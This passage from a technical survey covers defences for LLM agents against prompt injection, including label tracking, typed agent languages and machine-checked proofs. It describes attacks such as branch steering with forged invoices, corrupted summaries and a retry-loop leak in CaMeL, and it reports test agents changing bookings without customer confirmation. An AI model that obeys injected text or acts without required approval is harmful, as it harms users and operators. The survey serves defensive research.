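A planner cannot plan a task in advance if a step depends on text the planner is not allowed to read. "Do what it says in this file" is an extreme example. By the FIDES team's count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

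If the planner can list the possible next steps, the quarantined model can choose among them by giving a typed answer, as in the calendar example. The planner can also write a branch for each case beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to computer-use agents, which operate a mouse and keyboard and normally examine the screen before every click. The planner instead writes one large plan without seeing the screen, and a quarantined model reports at each branch which case applies.

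These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and a typical run left about half of its plan's steps unused. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that watch the screen. Planning in advance is therefore possible even in an unpredictable setting, but it greatly reduces performance.

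Neither method helps if the file can contain instructions for any action. The user then has to endorse the file, as in PRUDENTIA, or approve each action that follows from it.

### Branch steering

These designs provide *control-flow integrity*, the property that untrusted data cannot add new actions to the plan. An attacker can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Suppose a plan pays overdue invoices immediately and sends all others to a person for review:

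```
overdue = ask_quarantined("Is this invoice overdue?", invoice, TrueOrFalse)
if overdue then order_payment(...) else send_for_review(invoice)
```

A supplier who writes "overdue" on a forged invoice avoids the review. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, the plan has a branch for closing cookie notices. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it and lands on a malicious site.

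Label checks can stop the invoice attack. SPA would raise the pc to untrusted inside both branches and reject the payment. But Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL and FIDES without their policies, because applying a policy requires knowing what an action does, and a click can close a notice or transfer money depending on what is under the pointer. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer. They also built attacks on each check, and regard any defence of this kind as probabilistic.

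*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense, COBRA, that checks what a click causes instead of the click itself. Before COBRA reads any untrusted text, its planner writes limits for each branch, such as which websites the branch may contact and which values it may send. Separate programs then inspect every web request and tool call and block those that exceed the current branch's limits. The fake cookie notice can still trick the agent into clicking, but the request to the malicious site fails.

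On COBRA's own benchmark of 101 tasks, steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against an agent with a separate planner and quarantined model, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the second agent's utility.

However, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, which are the same limits COBRA enforces. This excludes attacks that steer the agent into a permitted branch with permitted values. For example, if the limits allow payments to registered suppliers, a false "overdue" still gets a registered supplier paid without review. COBRA limits what each branch can do, but an attacker can still choose which branch runs. On websites without an approved description of their operations, the limits are also coarser because COBRA can check only which site a request goes to.

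### Corrupted values

An attacker who cannot change the steps of a plan may still change the data in it. In the FIDES paper's example, an agent summarizes emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent takes exactly the planned steps but sends the colleague an empty summary.

A policy can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of action, but this blocks summaries of untrusted text altogether. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes endorsing a value for one purpose only. For example, a coding agent might find the name of a faulty file in an untrusted error log. Ordinary code checks the name and releases it to the "file path" argument of one tool. The same text cannot choose the tool, count as an approval or fill any other protected argument.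 In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the system completed 231 tasks safely, and he observed no unauthorized value or action getting through.

The released value is only as reliable as the check. Santos-Grueiro states that his guarantee does not cover whether the checks are complete, and a change to the right file can still be bad. For an account number on an invoice, the check would again have to rely on the company's supplier register.

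## A machine-checked guarantee for agent programs

CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter tracking labels correctly, which nobody has proved. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that its label tracking is sound for every program written in it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs. The language can express planners, quarantined models and agents that write and run their own code.

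LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions and calls to them. It has no type system, so a program that treats a number as a function or breaks a label rule fails when it runs. Static types can also handle functions. Steve Zdancewic's thesis, *Programming Languages for Information Security*, covers languages that have recursive, higher-order functions and a compiler that verifies the programmer's secrecy and integrity constraints. But an agent may run code that a language model wrote long after the agent itself was compiled, so LLMbda attaches a label to every value and updates the labels at each step.

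### Conversations with labels

At any time an LLMbda program has one current conversation with the model, which is a list of messages with a single label. This is the context label of earlier sections. Four operations act on it:

```
send e     add the value of e to the conversation as a prompt
recv       get the model's reply, add it to the conversation and run it as code
fork e     run e on a copy of the conversation, then restore the original
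clear      empty the conversation
```

If the reply is a plain value, such as a number, running it just returns that value. With `conv` for the conversation's label and `pc` for the program-counter label, the rules are:

```
send e     requires pc ⊑ conv ;  conv becomes conv ⊔ label(e)
recv       requires pc ⊑ conv ;  the reply runs with its pc set to conv
clear      requires pc ⊑ conv ;  conv becomes pc
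fork e     restores the old conversation and its label ;
           the result of e keeps its own label
```

In the rule for `send`, `label(e)` includes any labels nested inside the value, such as those on the fields of a record.

The `recv` rule covers generated code. If the conversation contains untrusted text, the reply runs under an untrusted pc, so everything it computes is untrusted. The proofs assume nothing about how the program turns a reply into code, so they still hold if an attacker makes the model produce strange output.

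With these operations, a quarantined model is a short library function:

```
quarantine(p)  =  fork (clear ; send p ; recv)
```

Suppose the planner uses it to ask for the total on an invoice:

| Step | Current conversation | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| before the call | the employee's request | public, trusted |
| `fork` | a copy of the request | public, trusted |
| `clear` | empty | public, trusted |
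| `send` | the question and the invoice | public, untrusted |
| `recv` | the question, the invoice and the answer | public, untrusted |
| end of `fork` | the employee's request | public, trusted |

The answer is labelled "public, untrusted", and the invoice never enters the planner's own conversation. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can change it or leave it out. The label rules apply either way. The `clear` operation can also reverse label creep. Under a trusted pc, it resets the conversation's label to trusted, but it also removes everything the model has read.

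### Why a secret branch may not send

The condition `pc ⊑ conv` stops programs like this one, in which `balance` is secret and the conversation starts out public:

```
send "Write a short reply to the supplier."
if balance > 10000 then send "Offer to pay today."
recv
```

LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule and stops the program at the second `send`, because the pc is secret and the conversation is public. Raising the conversation's label to secret at that point would not be enough, because the label would rise only when the balance is high. When the balance is low, the conversation would stay public, and the missing message would reveal the balance. This is Fenton's leak, with a conversation in place of a variable. As before, stopping the program can still leak information.

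A programmer can avoid the halt by sending the condition as data:

```
send ("Offer to pay today if this is true: ", balance > 10000)
```

This line runs whatever the balance is, so the conversation becomes secret in every run. The reply is then secret too and can't go to the supplier.

Tools need to check labels, so LLMbda also has a test, written `l ? e`, that returns true if the label of `e` may flow to `l`. A related command, `assert`, stops the program if the test fails. For example, a payment tool can begin by asserting that the recipient is trusted. The test's answer carries the label `pc ⊔ l`, whatever the label of `e`. This is safe because an observer who may see the answer may also see anything labelled `l` or below. If `e` is hidden from that observer, its label cannot flow to `l`, so the answer is false whatever `e` contains.

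### Comparing probabilities when some runs never finish

A model's replies are random, so the guarantee has to compare probabilities. Volpano and Smith's probabilistic noninterference did this for threads by comparing runs step by step. LLMbda's theorem compares only the final conversation and final value.

For each starting point, every possible result has some probability. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs hang, crash or break a label rule. Together they form a *subdistribution*. Adding the probabilities of results that an observer cannot tell apart gives that observer's view of the subdistribution.

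If every run finished, one could simply require equal probabilities whatever the secrets were. Unfinished runs make the definition harder. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the probabilities among runs that finish, which turned out to be wrong. The problem shows up in a program that has the model pick "yes" or "no" at random, hangs if the answer is "yes" and a secret bit is 1, and otherwise publishes the answer:

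| Secret bit | "yes" | "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The secret affects only whether the program finishes, which a termination-insensitive guarantee is supposed to allow. But among the runs that finish, "yes" has probability 0.5 in the first row and 0 in the second, so the program would fail the comparison.

The definition they settled on follows a general recipe from *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022). Instead of equal observations, it asks for *compatible* ones:

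```
μ and ν are compatible  if there is a subdistribution ω with
                        μ(q) ≤ ω(q)  and  ν(q) ≤ ω(q)  for every result q
```

Two subdistributions are compatible if letting some of the unfinished runs finish could make them equal. This is possible exactly when the larger of the two probabilities for each result, summed over all results, is at most 1. In the table the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the rows are compatible. A program that always publishes the secret bit gives one result with probability 1 for one secret and a different result with probability 1 for the other. The sum is 2, so the program fails.

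*Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* is the following property, which Garby and colleagues proved for every LLMbda program without endorsement and for every observer:

```
If    two starting points look the same to the observer,
then  the observer's two subdistributions of results are compatible.
```

The definition reduces to the ordinary termination-insensitive guarantee when the model is deterministic, and it requires equal probabilities when the program always finishes. After deriving it, Garby and colleagues found that Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar had proposed essentially the same definition in 2011 for programs that flip coins, and that Dominique Unruh had used an equivalent condition in cryptography.

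### A proof that skips hidden work

Proving compatibility requires finding a suitable ω, which comes from a second set of rules for running LLMbda programs. Under these *skipping* rules, as soon as a label rises above what the observer may see, the program skips that computation and returns an empty placeholder.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the observer's subdistributions for the two starting points under the normal rules, and ω₀ and ω₁ those under the skipping rules. The proof establishes this chain:

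```
μ₀  ≤  ω₀  =  ω₁  ≥  μ₁
```

The inequalities hold because hidden work can prevent a visible result from appearing, by hanging or breaking a rule, but cannot change the result. Skipping hidden work therefore makes each visible result at least as likely. The middle equality holds because the two starting points differ only in hidden data, which the skipping rules never use. Since ω₀ is a subdistribution, it satisfies the definition of compatibility.

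Smith and Alpízar achieved the same effect by deleting the hidden commands from the program's text. That doesn't work for LLMbda because some of the code does not exist until the model writes it. The skipping has to happen during execution, following a set of 76 rules.

### How much one run can leak

Compatibility limits how far apart the visible results can be. The *statistical distance* between two subdistributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. It is at most the average probability of getting no result:

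```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|   ≤   ( none(μ) + none(ν) ) / 2
```

If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 6% of the time with another, the distance is at most (0.02 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.04 per run. These numbers reach the limit exactly:

| | "yes" | "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| first secret | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| second secret | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The larger probabilities add up to 0.50 + 0.50 = 1, so the two rows are compatible, and the distance is (0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04. If the two secrets are equally likely, someone who guesses from one published answer, or flips a coin when there is none, is right 52% of the time. Someone who also treats a missing answer as evidence is right 53% of the time.

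Repeated runs remove most of this protection. The bounds for independent runs add up, so ten runs allow a distance of 0.4. At 25 runs the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. An attacker can also easily tell the two secrets apart by counting failures. In 1,000 runs, the program above fails about 20 times with the first secret and about 60 times with the second. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) likewise notes that, for implicit flows in general, enough attempts can reveal a whole secret through a small leak.

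An LLMbda program cannot repeat the experiment on itself because it cannot catch a label error and continue. But an outside program can repeat it by restarting the LLMbda program after each failure, and an employee can do the same by repeatedly resubmitting a failed request.

### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found such an outside program in CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but it runs inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again when a plan fails. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and the loop does not track that dependence. Each attempt can therefore reveal one bit, and an attacker's text can use the loop to repeat the process until the whole secret has leaked. The loop also starts each new attempt with clean labels, even though error messages from the last attempt influence the new plan. CaMeL censors those messages, but without a formal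 guarantee.

The other gap, the one in Fenton's example, is inside the interpreter. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, not when a secret makes the plan skip it. In LLMbda, the condition on `send` closes this gap for conversations, and ordinary variables never change after the program first sets them.

They also noticed that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into text. A year earlier, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommended a purpose-built language.

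### Endorsement that cannot release secrets

LLMbda includes endorsement because an agent that pays bills needs it. Endorsing a value as trusted leaves its secrecy label unchanged and gives it the integrity label of the current program counter (pc), so code that a model wrote after reading an invoice cannot endorse anything.

A second theorem shows that endorsement does not weaken secrecy. For any observer who ignores integrity labels, secrets do not affect what the observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. This holds whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. A badly designed endorsement rule could have let a program leak a secret while relabelling it.

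The theorem protects one half of the label, confidentiality or integrity, while the program relabels the other. With the halves swapped, the same proof shows that integrity survives declassification. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a program that must relabel both halves, such as the login page discussed earlier. LLMbda also does not require endorsed values to be public, so it lacks the protection against mauling that transparent endorsement provides.

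Repeated endorsement can undo the pc's protection. If a program endorses an invoice's text and then shows it to the planner, the planner's conversation stays trusted, and any code the planner writes next can endorse freely. Garby and colleagues suggest marking every endorsed value and endorsing through a library function that rejects marked values. They have no formal definition of what the mark achieves, but the theorems still apply because the language's rules don't change.

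### From the proof to a running program

A proof about a language guarantees little if the software that runs it behaves differently. The LLMbda interpreter is written in Lean, the same system that checks the proofs, and a further theorem connects the interpreter to the noninterference theorems. The interpreter takes as input an imaginary table with a reply for every possible call and conversation. The theorem states that if the table is filled in at random, according to the model's probabilities, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the noninterference theorems use. For example, if a program has the model flip a coin twice, with a 0.3 chance of heads each time, and counts the heads, the interpreter and the theorems both give probabilities of 0.49 for no heads, 0.42 for one and 0.09 for two.

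Garby and colleagues believe this is the first agent software for which machine-checked security theorems cover the running program itself. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. During a real run, the replies come from a model over the network, and the proofs do not cover the code that calls the model.

### The banking tests

To test whether the language is practical, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori and ran the agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Like CaMeL, Randori has a model write a complete plan before it reads any untrusted data. Plans often contain mistakes, but retrying after a failure on real data would make the planner's conversation untrusted. Randori therefore first runs draft plans on made-up bank data with harmless versions of the tools, corrects them until they work, and then writes the final plan. The planner decides at that point which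 values to endorse.

The banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. Each combination was run three times with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5), and the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. Both successes were with GPT-5.2 on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies. The attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent request, and the planner had endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also cannot complete the task when the file is genuine.

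They also tested CaMeL with two of the models. The utility figures are for runs without attacks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not complete, so the last column counts completed runs with both models.

| Agent | Utility, GPT-5.2 | Utility, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

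With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs and CaMeL without policies completed 32. The runs covered 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way, and these results don't show which is more useful. With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL without policies completed more runs than Randori.

Randori's lead over CaMeL with policies is larger, but Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. For example, its tool for scheduling a payment checks that the amount is trusted but does not check the recipient. Endorsement explains only part of the lead. With MiMo-v2.5, removing it lowered Randori's utility from 64.6% to 54.2%, still well above CaMeL's 37.5%. Looser policies probably account for some of the rest. A fair comparison would give both agents the same policies.

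The systems' attack results barely differ. CaMeL without policies does not enforce its labels, yet it resisted 617 of 622 attacks. Garby and colleagues explain this by dividing the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never be part of a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test the labels. Attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policies in two cases from the group of 97, both involving a task to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner had written a loop that could carry out any instruction it found, so the file's contents determined the actions.

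AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, and none of them got past CaMeL's policies in these runs, even though CaMeL's tracking has gaps. A system can therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark and still have a flaw that could leak a whole secret. The evidence for LLMbda's soundness comes from the proofs, and the benchmark mainly shows that an agent written in the language can do useful work.

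### Where the theorem stops

The language's formal model assumes that each reply is a fresh random draw that depends only on the current conversation's text. A service whose replies also depend on earlier requests violates this assumption. If it kept the text of an invoice from a quarantined call and used it in a later reply to the planner, that reply would be labelled trusted even though `clear` had not removed the invoice's influence. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same condition for a system with a quarantined model, and leaves it to the surrounding infrastructure to ensure that the service keeps nothing between requests.

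Source labels must also be correct, because LLMbda, like RTBAS, treats unlabelled data as public and trusted. The published list of Randori's tools includes an untrusted label only for file contents, not for the user's transaction history, even though anyone who sends the user money can choose the transaction's subject line.

The theorem also treats tools and data as part of the program. In the banking tests, a payment is a new entry in a record, and AgentDojo receives the updated record when the program ends. A real payment takes effect immediately, so if a program pays one bill and then breaks a label rule, the payment has already gone through. The theorem does not cover that payment, because it applies only to the results of runs that finish. Randori makes this problem more likely than necessary, because label errors do not appear during practice and may first occur in the real run. Garby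 and colleagues list label checks during practice and better models of tools as future work.

Finally, LLMbda programs are sequential. The language cannot run two computations at once or send a message to another process, so the theorem does not cover racing threads or agents that call each other in parallel. It also does not cover leaks through whether a program terminates, so a concurrent version would have to handle how these leaks multiply across threads.

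Lean can check other properties of systems with many agents. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon in which agents start other agents and exchange mail. Its theorems show, for example, that a new agent's permissions never exceed those of the agent that started it. But L3M does not yet label data, so an agent with permission to pay invoices may still pay a forged one.

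## Agents written in typed languages

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) tracks labels at run time because a model writes some of the code after the agent has started. But a running agent can also call a compiler to type-check that code. Several recent systems use agents written in Haskell or Scala that run model-written code only after it passes the type check.

### How a type restricts a model

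Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, present ELBA, a Haskell library with one main function:

```
agent :: Definitions -> Prompt -> t
```

ELBA takes a prompt and a list of functions the model may use, and returns a value of type `t`, whatever type the surrounding program needs at that point. It asks the model for a Haskell expression of that type, checks the expression and runs it. If the check fails, the model gets the compiler's error message and tries again.

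Haskell's types also record *effects*, such as writing a file or using the network. If `t` is `Int`, the model's code can only compute a number. If a user asks a calculator agent to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may write code that does both, but the compiler rejects that code because its type includes the effect `IO`. Standard Haskell has a few loopholes that hide effects, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell removes them.

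Programmers can also define narrower types. In the invoice system, only the register's lookup function might be able to create a value of type `Registered Account`:

```
lookupSupplier :: Name -> PayIO (Registered Account)
orderPayment   :: Registered Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

The model can then compare and sort accounts, but code that sends money to an account number copied from an invoice does not compile. The model can still write code that pays the wrong registered supplier. Zhou and colleagues tested the same technique on bibliographies, where the types allow only entries fetched from DBLP, a computer science database. Over 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

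The main theorem applies to any condition on the possible sequences of tool calls that the host language guarantees for all programs of a given type. If every piece of generated code must pass the type check, programs of that type with agent calls also satisfy the condition. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer and evaluates it. Generated code can itself contain agent calls, so the proof uses induction on a fixed limit to how deeply they nest.

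The theorem requires the surrounding program, including its retry logic, to be in the same language, because code outside the language can leak information, as CaMeL's Python retry loop does. The theorem also treats the model as a deterministic function, so it does not give a probabilistic guarantee like LLMbda's.

### Labels inside LIO

ELBA uses LIO for information flow. LIO is the run-time labelling library whose threaded version appeared in the section on threads. The confidentiality part of an LIO label records who may observe the data, and the integrity part records which sources influenced it. Each computation has a *current label*, which serves as the context label because it rises as the computation reads data.

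LIO computations have the type `DC a`, where `a` is the type of the result. The compiler ensures that model-written code of this type has effects only through LIO's operations. LIO compares the labels at run time and raises an error if a flow is forbidden. The code therefore cannot bypass the label checks, but it can compile and still fail them.

An LIO function called `toLabeled` runs a computation separately and returns its result in a sealed container of type `Labeled a`. The caller's label stays as it was unless the caller opens the container. With slightly simplified types, the invoice planner could use it like this:

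```
sendNote :: Supplier -> Labeled Text -> DC ()
payRent  :: DC ()

planner supplier = do
    note <- toLabeled (agent tools "Read the new invoice and draft a reply.")
    sendNote supplier note
    payRent
```

Haskell infers from `sendNote` that the subagent must produce text. All data in this example is public, so only integrity matters:

| Step | Subagent's current label | Planner's current label |
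|---|---|---|
| the planner starts the subagent | trusted | trusted |
| the subagent reads the invoice | untrusted | trusted |
| the subagent looks up the supplier's website | untrusted | trusted |
| the subagent returns a draft, sealed and labelled untrusted | – | trusted |
| the planner sends the sealed draft | – | trusted |
| the planner pays the rent | – | trusted |

If the subagent follows an instruction in the invoice to call `payRent`, LIO blocks the call because the subagent's label is untrusted. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, which has no tools, this subagent keeps all its tools, and the labels determine which calls succeed. `sendNote` checks the draft's label against the recipient without showing the draft to the planner.

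The planner still has to wait for the subagent, so an invoice that keeps the subagent busy also delays the rent payment. If the subagent reads a secret, the length of the wait can reveal something about it. LIO's threaded version closes this channel by raising the label of any thread that waits, but here that would raise the planner's label, which the separate subagent is meant to prevent.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using four recent models. The standard attacks all failed against both systems, even without policies, so they did not test the labels. The researchers therefore simulated successful injections by modifying ELBA so that a subagent that received text containing an attack got that text as its entire prompt. The table gives the range across the models.

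| System | Tasks completed without attacks, of 21 | Simulated injections stopped, of 735 | Tasks completed during them, of 735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA with policies | 8–10 | 735 | 294–351 |
| ELBA without policies | 14–18 | 425–621 | 494–558 |
| CaMeL with policies | 4–6 | not tested | not tested |
| CaMeL without policies | 13–17 | not tested | not tested |

The middle column is good evidence that the labels work even when the model obeys the attacker. But the policies also cut the number of tasks completed during the simulated injections by a third or more. ELBA's lead over CaMeL is harder to interpret because the two systems enforce different policies, and ELBA took about three times as long. Writing typed code was not a serious obstacle, since ELBA needed about one retry for every eight runs and only 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the retry limit.

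### Capabilities in types

In CaMeL, a capability is a tag that describes a piece of data. In programming languages, the word usually means a value that grants permission to do something, such as use the network. Code without the value cannot perform the action.

In ELBA's file library, a program needs a value of type `Path` to read a file, and it cannot make one from ordinary text. It can only narrow a `Path` it already has, for example from a folder to a file inside it. A run-time check follows symbolic links and rejects any result outside the original folder.

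Many agents instead compare the text of each shell command with a list of rules. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug report about the coding agent Claude Code, which checked only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden commands.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* uses Scala, where an experimental feature called capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use:

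```
Text -> Text              uses no capabilities
Text ->{network} Text     may use the network
```

A function of the first type can summarize a secret document but cannot send it anywhere. The agent submits Scala code as a tool call, and the compiler checks the code before it runs. A single library controls all access to files, processes, the network and subagents. The compiler also enforces a "safe mode" that forbids type casts and reflection, since either could hide a capability from the compiler. Exceptions may not contain capabilities, because an exception could carry one out of the code meant to confine it.

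*LACUNA* (2026), another Scala system, treats an agent call as a hole in a program that the model must fill with code of the right type. Its design should work in any statically typed language that tracks effects or capabilities, as long as a running program can recompile code and show the model which variables are in scope.

Like L3M's permissions, capability types limit what code can do, but not who can influence what it does. To stop a payment to an account copied from a forged invoice, a system needs labels or a restricted type such as `Registered Account`.

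### The order of one agent's actions

The idea behind session types can also restrict the order of an agent's tool calls. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that gives each agent a protocol. The protocol for an agent that issues refunds might be:

| State | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify the customer's identity | verified or denied |
| verified | propose a refund | awaiting approval |
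| awaiting approval | a person approves or rejects it | refunded or denied |

Concordat checks the protocol when the programmer defines the agent. Every state must be reachable and have a route to a final state, so the agent can never reach a dead end. If another programmer extends the agent with a tool that leads directly to "refunded", Concordat rejects the extension.

Nobody can type-check the model itself, so Concordat enforces the protocol at run time. On each turn it offers the model only the tools the current state permits, and rejects any other call before it takes effect.

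Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents with simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. He instructed the customers to resist the first request for confirmation with a reply such as "just do it and stop asking".

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
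| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. The zeros were guaranteed, because Concordat and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The standard agent's violations are more informative, particularly since τ-bench often missed them. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

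The protocol in this test has only two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". A message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" unlocks every tool that changes bookings, with any arguments, until the customer's next message. The protocol therefore does not ensure that the agent makes the change the customer agreed to.

### Coordination between agents

Concordat covers one agent at a time. Several agents working together can also deadlock, with each waiting for a message that never comes. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) addresses this with a language based on message sequence charts, a telecommunications standard for drawing the messages between participants. The programmer writes one description of the whole workflow, and a tool called ZipperGen derives a program for each agent. The language treats a model call as an opaque function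 with typed inputs and outputs.

Each decision in a workflow belongs to one participant. Suppose the planner decides whether a clerk should check an invoice:

```
if suspicious @ Planner then
    Planner → Clerk :  invoice
    Clerk   → Payer :  verdict
else
    do nothing
Planner → Payer :  order
```

The payer should wait for a verdict only if the planner found the invoice suspicious, but the payer gets no message in the workflow about what the planner decided. ZipperGen therefore adds control messages in which the planner sends its decision to the clerk and the payer. With these messages added, every well-typed workflow can be split into separate programs.

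Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs are free from deadlock, meaning that any partial run can continue to a complete one. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result. The result assumes that every loop eventually ends and does not cover model calls that never return.

ZipperGen announces the result of `suspicious` to every participant in either branch, so the control messages can leak secrets if that result depends on confidential data. Telling everyone involved avoids the rule in multiparty session types that uninformed participants must behave the same way in both branches.

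Neither Concordat nor ZipperGen tracks whether a message's content is trusted. Like session types, ZipperGen checks only what type of data a message contains, so an order with a forged account number passes. The guarantee also holds if the planner skips the clerk because of the forged invoice.

Models can write ZipperGen workflows too. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents, with ten runs per model. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt every time, but only six of the ten gave the right answer. The other four workflows misapplied an instruction about division by zero. Three models never produced a valid workflow within eight attempts.

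### Checking configuration files

Many developers define agents in configuration files that name a model, a prompt and some tools. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates such files into a small typed language and checks whether the result is a complete program, for example whether an agent that works in a loop has some way to stop. The proof assistant Coq has checked proofs that well-typed programs do not fail in undefined ways and that loops with a step limit end, provided each model and tool call returns.

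Liu ran the checker on 835 public configurations from GitHub and found that 786 (94.1%) were "structurally incomplete". The most common errors were a missing tool for ending the loop (483 files), a missing system prompt (282) and a missing model (51).

The figure measures how often the file alone fails to describe a complete agent, not how often agents malfunction. More than half of the files were for CrewAI, a framework whose developers normally define tools in Python code. Liu also inspected 50 errors from other frameworks by hand. The part was missing in 27 cases, and the program supplied it elsewhere in the other 23. The checker's precision was therefore 54% (95% confidence interval 40% to 67%).

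When the checker also read the accompanying Python code, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a larger sample of 175. The 100% figure is less certain because Liu relied on general knowledge of the framework for CrewAI files instead of inspecting each one. A refined version of the check found that only 88 of the 483 agents without a stopping tool had no other way to stop. Those 88 were about 11% of all the configurations.

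None of this is a security property. In Liu's language, every model call has the type `Str → Str`, whether the input text comes from the user or an attacker. But the survey does show a practical obstacle to adding labels to existing agents, because their configuration files often leave out part of the program that a checker would have to analyse.

### Types inferred from a run

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies types to agents that were not written in a typed language. Before an agent makes a tool call, the system builds a graph of what the call depends on. Tools and known data sources start with labels for confidentiality and integrity. Every other node gets the join of the labels of the nodes it depends on, and the system blocks the call if a label is not allowed to flow to its destination. For example, if the account number for a payment came from an invoice, the graph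 includes that dependency and the payment fails the check.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility without attacks fell only from 73% to 72%. In the same comparison, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% but a utility of 48%. The utility figures overstate AgentArmor's usefulness, though, because it stops the whole run when it flags a possible attack. Under the strongest attacks, the protected GPT-4o agent completed only about 30% of its tasks.

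AgentArmor's protection depends on the graph being right, and a language model infers many of the graph's links by reading the run and judging which earlier text led to each action. If it misses the link from the invoice to the account number, the payment looks trusted. Such mistakes are more dangerous in AgentArmor than in RTBAS because AgentArmor judges the links after the agent's model has read everything, so text that it overlooks can still have shaped the call.

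An attacker could also write text to mislead the model that draws the graph. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors could let attackers bypass the system, and the standard AgentDojo attacks in their tests do not target the model. Most of the failures they found came from tasks like the one Randori failed on, in which the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions. AgentArmor can forbid this, but then legitimate tasks of the same kind also fail.

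### What each approach checks

| Approach | What it checks | When | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, with LIO | permitted effects; labels on data | effects before model-written code runs, labels while it runs | the whole agent is in Haskell without loopholes; source labels and tool policies are correct |
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | which capabilities code can use | before model-written code runs | safe mode has no loopholes; the library is the only route to the outside |
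| Sikaroudi | order of one agent's tool calls | protocol at definition, calls at run time | the events that change the state, such as a "yes", are reliable |
| Bollig and colleagues | order of messages and absence of deadlock | before the workflow runs | loops end and model calls return |
| Liu | completeness of a configuration | before deployment | the files it reads describe the whole agent |
| Wang and colleagues | labels on a reconstructed graph | before each tool call, after the model has chosen it | a language model finds every dependency that matters |

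## When agents call other agents

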